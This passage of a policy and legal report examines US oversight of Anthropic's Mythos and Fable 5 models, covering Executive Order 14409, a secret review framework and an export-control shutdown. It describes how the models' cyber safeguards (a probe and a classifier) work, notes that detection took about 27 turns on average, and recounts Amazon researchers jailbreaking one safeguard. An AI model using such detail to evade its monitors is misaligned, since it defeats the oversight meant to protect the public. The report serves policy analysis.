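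That same week, officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The government thus wanted its own agencies to use the model while asking Anthropic not to offer it to more companies. No statute gave the White House a veto over Anthropic's choice of partners, so it could only object and negotiate.

On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, twice as many as it had proposed in April. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the expansion to several weeks of collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not explain how the company and the White House resolved their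 disagreement.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. It concerns models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. The timing and subject of the order suggest that Mythos Preview was part of the reason officials decided to review releases themselves. Until then, a private company had been able to develop such a capability, use it internally for six weeks and decide who else would get it.

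### Restraint, publicity and the choice of partners

The argument for withholding the model is that a general release would have handed attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos*. Nobody can test that prediction, but the British and American results make the danger credible. Withholding the model could only delay the danger, though, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. The benefit of the delay depended on how many flaws defenders could fix in that time.

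The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found the small number of patches odd, and objected that Anthropic wanted the public's trust without releasing details. He is right that outsiders could not check most of the figures. The government tests mainly measured how well the model could attack, so they do not refute his claim about finding flaws, but they do count against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to get attention. The company also gave up two months of general sales. It may still have gained from the publicity, since a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its developer, but that doesn't make the precaution unnecessary.

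The complaint about large firms is stronger. Most of the launch partners were among the world's biggest technology companies. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offered access to the model through their cloud services, and others sell security products that they could improve using what they learned. Anthropic's donations to open-source security were worth 4% of the usage credits it promised.

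Anthropic had a sensible reason to start with these companies. A fix to Windows or Firefox also protects people outside Glasswing, and for most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital also runs its own software and networks, which no partner will check. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

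Anthropic chose the organizations that got early access by its own criteria, and no law gave those it left out a right to apply or appeal. Leaving the choice to the White House would not obviously have been fairer, since officials wanted a shorter list and published no criteria. On the evidence available in April, Anthropic was right to hold the model back. Its authority to decide which hospitals and water companies got protection first is much harder to justify, because it came only from having built the model.

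### Fable 5, a version for the public

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to existing Mythos users, including the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*.

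Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how the cyber safeguards work. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a second AI model trained to recognise harmful cyber requests checks it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. When this happens in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Other detectors cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

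A user whose cyber request triggers the safeguards should therefore get no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered. Many defenders are among these users, because Anthropic blocked work with both offensive and defensive uses. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to trigger the safeguards over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later defended a similar burden on biologists on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

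Anthropic's scaling policy still had no cyber threshold, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has one. The framework's lower tier covers models that give attackers meaningful help but need people to complete large operations, and its upper tier covers models that can run novel attacks entirely by themselves. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier and added the safeguards anyway. As in April, it was more cautious than its written thresholds required. If the thresholds keep lagging behind the company's view of the danger, they will be a poor guide to its future decisions.

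Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the company's stated reason for the release was that its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, but they took 27 turns on average, by which time the model had often done some of the work, and a real attacker would try harder to disguise the task. Outside testers, whom Anthropic rewarded for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that specialist teams failed too. This is good evidence but not proof, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one success about every 330 hours. Anthropic called a jailbreak extremely difficult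 but not impossible.

On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards that a general release would need. It may have finished its tests that week, or it may have lowered its standard for sufficient safeguards. Anthropic had not published that standard in advance, so outsiders could not tell which. The US government forced Fable 5 offline later that month.

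## Executive Order 14409: classified tests and an unpublished framework

When the White House objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had no procedure for reviewing such a model. Officials drafted an executive order to create one. On 20 May the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it the next afternoon. It canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

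*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a phone call Trump received that morning from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a "voluntary" review could become a licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead.

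The draft placed few demands on developers. Most of it directed the government to secure its own computers, and the part on new models already disclaimed any licensing requirement. The main burden on a developer was a 90-day review window before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

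Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters called for mandatory testing. Officials soon went back to the text, and government records include a seven-page draft dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June. The review window was now 30 days, according to Mondaq.

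### Section 3, step by step

The signed text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers the release of new models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. It does not mention biological weapons or any other non-cyber danger that AISI and CAISI test for.

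| Role under section 3 | Officials |
| --- | --- |
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | The secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA Director) and Homeland Security (through the head of its cyber agency, CISA) |
| Advise on both tasks | The White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the NIST Director) |
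| Make the determination about covered frontier models | The NSA Director |
| Advise on that determination | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA Director and others from the Department of War |

Summaries of the order often assign these roles differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the NSA in charge of the benchmark and leaves the Treasury out of that task. Under the order, the same three departments share both tasks. The NSA Director has sole authority only over the determination, and he must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, advises on the benchmark but is not guaranteed a role in the determination.

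The order is less clear about what the NSA Director determines. Section 3(a) requires the departments to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and its next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Read literally, this gives the Director the power to set the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes this to mean that the Director decides which models are covered. That reading makes more practical sense, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names no other official to do it.

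Under the framework, a developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early.

Under the order, the government gets access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports have often misplaced this period. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP article in The Standard, places the submission 30 days before public release. If a developer wants its partners to start on 1 October, the government's access begins on 1 September at the earliest. The public release comes after the partners' access begins, and the order sets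 no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that follows every step could wait well over a month between giving the government access and releasing the model to the public.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week and still comply with the text. Section 3 does not require the developer to wait for the results or specify what happens if the tests go badly.

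The order gives a purpose for choosing trusted partners, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but no criteria. An earlier section lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. This was a useful correction, because Project Glasswing had largely started with big technology companies. But the order provides no way for a hospital to apply to be a trusted partner.

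Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite that section as authority to forbid a launch. But section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the government used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic later that month. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave off a partner list cannot sue under the order to get on it. The disclaimer in section 3(c) therefore did not resolve Sacks's worry about a de facto licence.

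### A framework finished in private

The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework*, 2026). Officials got involved in releases before the framework was final. By the end of July they had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and had staged the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Google had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

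On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". Company staff went to the White House the next day to review it. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Semafor, that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. Both accounts can be true if a few small companies attended and most were not invited.

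Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only companies in the process would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires officials to classify the benchmark but does not require them to classify or publish the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the White House would not "broadcast" material to the world just because it was unclassified.

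On 12 August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were still working on testing standards and the roles of NIST and CISA. The NSA already had a leading role. Later that month, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

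### What is known of its contents

Nearly everything the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended briefings. They told Axios the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

This differs from the order, which bases coverage on cyber ability and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. The classified threshold may supply the precision that the framework lacks, but if so, not all the companies knew by September. People familiar with the process told Axios that month that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how officials would define a covered model. One of them described the official definition as "you know what I mean".

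Companies submit closed models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who says companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces". CBS News (2026) found that participants do not have to publish results or even disclose that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the company had submitted Astra for review.

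The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is a large exemption, since downloadable weights cannot be recalled once released. One practical reason for it is that Chinese companies publish many of the best open models and would have little incentive to submit them to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Another reason is that CAISI can test open models after their release.

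None of this explains the exemption for an American company that plans to publish a powerful model's weights and could easily show the model to the government first. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* describes the exemption as a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption is less dangerous for now because open models lag behind the best closed ones, but that lag may not last. A day after the briefing, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

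### Sixty pages withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. More than 25 groups from the left and the right also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to Stan, they argue that secrecy favours the largest developers because they know the rules and everyone else has to guess them.

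The government answered Protect Democracy on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. However, the government had to supply an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's account of that index gives the firmest facts available about the framework.

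The framework is a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. In August, the White House official quoted by Axios had seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials may have since classified all or part of it, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy.

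Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says it is withholding these messages because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

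That detail suggests that developers submit their customers' names and officials clear some or all of them. If so, a rural hospital or small utility would probably need to be a customer of one of those developers to be considered. The records also support half of Protect Democracy's charge, because officials did have a say in which customers got early access. The index does not show that they decided which companies could release a model.

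Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The government identified only one record, the draft order of 24 May, which includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A voluntary meeting needs little legal authority, but the lack of a fuller explanation would matter more if officials tried to penalise a developer for refusing to take part.

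### Why keep the threshold secret?

There is good reason to classify the benchmark. If the NSA published its test tasks and the score at which a model becomes covered, attackers could see which skills the agency considers most dangerous and look for a model just below the threshold, which the government might not have examined. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* discusses the danger that adversaries would reverse-engineer the benchmark. Publishing the tasks would also reveal any software flaws they used that were known only to the NSA.

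American developers could misuse a public threshold too, by adjusting a model until it scored just under it. Semafor's *View* adds a strategic reason for secrecy. It argues that the reviews cannot certify that a model is safe, and that their real use is to show the government early what is coming, which helps with both attack and defence. A government would want to keep that advantage private. This is probably why the NSA wants the models, but it makes the review less useful as a safety check for the public.

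These reasons justify hiding the tasks and the pass mark, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding how a company enters the process, who handles its model, how long a review lasts or what makes an organisation a suitable partner. In the Daily Signal's article, Chilson accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes the same distinction and also calls for publishing the definition of a covered model.

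Defenders of the secrecy also point out that the framework will keep changing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants it to stay flexible, and NDTV Profit quotes his prediction that a formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Formal rulemaking may be too slow for this technology, but the White House could publish a seven-page document and replace it whenever it liked, as developers do with their own safety policies.

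The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that if the criteria are classified, a company may not know beforehand whether its model meets them. The company has to plan a launch, promise dates to customers and book computing power months ahead, and a late finding that the model is covered could disrupt those plans. The reported "state of the art" condition makes coverage even harder to predict, because whether a model is state of the art depends partly on what rivals are about to release, which a developer cannot see.

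The order offers a partial remedy by letting a developer ask about a model while still building it and allowing officials to share their assessments "as appropriate". Officials could also tell a few cleared employees at each company where the threshold lies, which would solve most of the planning problem without helping attackers. That would work well for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff deal with these officials constantly. But a company that has never had a briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out.

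Even a well-connected developer would struggle to show that the NSA had made a mistake, because there is no published standard to argue from. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials work from some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and outside experts can later examine. Those systems rest on statutes. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote on LinkedIn that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. He said a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

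### A proposal for outside assessors

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which sets out a plan to fix the order without a new law. Liu's main criticism is that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether each model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed or the agency misreads a result, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to notice.

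The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director formally holds both powers, but this makes little practical difference. The NSA helps build the benchmark on any reading, and the Director can overrule everyone he consults.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres, private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and have worked with the agencies building the benchmark. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision,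 much as they do when authorising cloud services under FedRAMP.

This would be a real technical improvement, because a second team that ran the tests itself could find a faulty task or a configuration error of the kind that affected AISI's Zero Energy range. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks the existing contracts and facilities make it manageable. With a maximum of 30 days for each model, the assessors would have to work alongside the NSA rather than after it.

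The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A laboratory that depends on defence contracts could probably tell the NSA that a test was broken, but it might find it harder to object if officials used a sound test to favour one company or punish another. The assessments would presumably stay classified too, so Congress and the public would learn little more than they do now.

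Her other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The criteria might cover how essential a service is and how well its operator can protect an unreleased model. An organisation could then see whether it qualified, and a developer or a member of Congress could ask why officials had passed over a qualified organisation. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the NSA's threshold, and the White House could adopt them without amending the order.

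## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: export controls used to withdraw a released model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models released three days earlier. It was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and within hours it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

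### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report.

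Under export law, someone living in the United States can still count as a foreign person. *Deemed Exports*, a guidance page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exempts only citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status. A French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa therefore counts as foreign, as did many of Anthropic's own employees.

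Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans in the United States to use Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreign nationals inside the United States from using the model. Business customers were even harder to screen, because a company can build a model into its own software and send it requests from staff of many nationalities through one account.

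Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had approved, but those organisations also employ foreigners. When Lutnick later cleared some of the organisations, he specifically exempted their foreign employees. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It drew more attention than a partial block would have, but nobody has shown how Anthropic could have separated its users that evening.

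The shutdown was possible at all because Anthropic had not published the weights.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the administration himself. Amazon was unlikely to be biased against Anthropic, since it has invested billions of dollars in the company, supplies much of its computing power and was a partner in Project Glasswing.

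David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds the views of unnamed officials and of people close to the company. Anthropic published its account on 12 June and a longer one on 30 June.

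| | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the testers reached | The full cyber abilities of Mythos, which Sacks likened to a cyberweapon | A few simple software flaws that other public models could also find |
| What officials asked for | Fix the safeguard or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| How the company responded | It brushed off the concern, and chief executive Dario Amodei refused both options | It never refused to fix anything and stayed in contact throughout |
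| Why the order followed | A reluctant last resort | A misunderstanding and an overreaction |

The two accounts of the conversation are closer than they seem. Anthropic may have offered to work on the flaw but declined to take the product down within 90 minutes, which an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could fairly have called a refusal. Nobody has published a record of the calls.

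The dispute about severity matters more, and Anthropic has produced much more evidence on it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws that Amazon's researchers found as minor and previously known. The statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But when Anthropic gave the same task to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

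Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and it had a product used by hundreds of millions of people at stake. Some outsiders supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, spoke to technical staff involved and concluded that the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Most signatories were probably judging the policy and had not examined Amazon's report. Anthropic had brought in an outside bug hunter to assess Amazon's concerns, so not all the expert opinion was independent of the company.

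The government has published no technical evidence. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If that is true, Anthropic was badly wrong to describe the jailbreak as narrow. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred members to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, when they pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis.

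CAISI's reported view doesn't help him much. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that opinion, and strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the office that Kessler cited for the risk assessment thought well of the protections that officials considered too weak.

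The officials' best argument is that a more determined attacker might use the same method to get more than Amazon found. That was a good reason to demand urgent testing, and perhaps a short pause during the tests, but a weaker reason for an indefinite worldwide ban, especially when other companies still offered models with similar abilities.

Officials may have had another concern. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. That suspicion would explain the order's legal grounds, which concern foreign military intelligence, better than Amazon's findings do.

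Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic that spring. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to remove the company. Sacks denied any connection. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which made the suspicion harder to dismiss.

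The two sides also seem to disagree about what happened before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Fox Business' sources recalled officials telling the company that the launch would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. The order does not provide for approval, so even if officials told Anthropic to go ahead, their consent gave the company no legal protection three days later.

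### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which determine whether an item needs a licence for a given destination and user. BIS normally publishes a rule to add a control that applies to everyone.

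An "is informed" letter is much quicker. BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found the method familiar but the breadth unprecedented, because this letter covered every foreign national in the world.

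Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but he told the committee that BIS does not need their agreement to send an "is informed" letter. One department could therefore impose the restriction alone, although several would ordinarily review a request for an exception to it.

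Speed does not supply authority. Lutnick had to point to a law that allowed this particular restriction, and he cited two provisions.

### Military intelligence and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22

The first provision, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers foreign military intelligence. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. The regulation also lists specific agencies, such as Russia's GRU.

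The export controls define a military-intelligence use in terms of building, operating or repairing military equipment, which suits an AI model poorly. The rule about users fits better, because the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, would plainly want a model that can break into networks. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that public reports of the models' abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

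A risk in a few countries is hard to use as grounds for a ban covering every country. Commerce could argue that a hosted model is unusually easy to divert, since someone in Canada or Germany can relay questions for an agency in Moscow. That might justify checks on customers everywhere, but Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

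Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but section 744.22 requires BIS to review such applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic's realistic option was therefore to persuade Lutnick to change the order.

### Emerging technology and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)

The second provision, in the 2018 act itself, requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that he needs a licence. At first sight, the letter to Anthropic is exactly this kind of control.

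But the U.S. Code limits the power to technology that the government has identified through the process in the section's first subsection. The President leads that process together with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether a control would work, and they must give the public a chance to comment. On a plain reading, the government can impose an interim control before it writes a detailed regulation, but only after it has identified the technology.

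On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. The question is one of twelve in their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler's later statement that "is informed" letters need no interagency review does not answer it, because section 4817 has its own requirements. The second ground looks weak unless the government had already identified this kind of model as an emerging technology.

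Another obstacle is that the section forbids the secretary to use it to control technology that a separate sanctions law protects. That law exempts "informational materials", a category meant to let books, films and other information cross borders freely. Whether a model or its answers belong in that category is arguable, but at least one litigant soon made that claim.

### Does using a model export it?

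Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of items that the export rules cover. The hardest legal question is therefore whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and receives an answer.

*15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". If an American company shows a controlled design to an Iranian engineer in Boston, the law treats that as an export to Iran. This rule could explain how Lutnick's order applied to people who never left the United States.

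A deemed export requires a release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either through a spoken or written exchange. Whether a release has occurred therefore depends on what the controlled technology is. In the days after the order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

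Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, because giving them to a foreigner looks much like handing over a blueprint. The Biden administration tried to control weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

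The model's answers might also count as technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for a sophisticated cyber-attack, and Anthropic certainly releases each answer to the person who asked for it. This theory could support a control on some dangerous answers. Banning every use, including help with a recipe or a tax form, also requires arguing that Anthropic's safeguards cannot be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and that argument depends on the disputed jailbreak.

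Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. Answers the model has not yet written are also only potential information, and BIS has previously said that potential access is not a release.

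That leaves access itself, which is what Anthropic withdrew. The user sees no weights, source code or design. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS advised that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use. Congress would have had little reason to consider that bill if BIS already had the power.

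Commerce's best reply is that users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving people access to the model starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not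 make giving access to a model one. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can be automated and a rival does not need an exact copy to benefit.

Rozenshtein called Commerce's authority "plausible", but thought the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was legally dubious. The Harvard essay concludes that Commerce's authority is novel and uncertain. The two views are closer than they sound, because Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Commerce has a respectable case for controlling the weights and perhaps some dangerous answers. Its case is weakest for ordinary access by foreign customers, and without that part of the order Anthropic would not have had to withdraw Fable 5.

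### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, took the question to federal court in Washington on 23 June, naming Lutnick among the defendants. It employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada and used Fable 5 to build its product.

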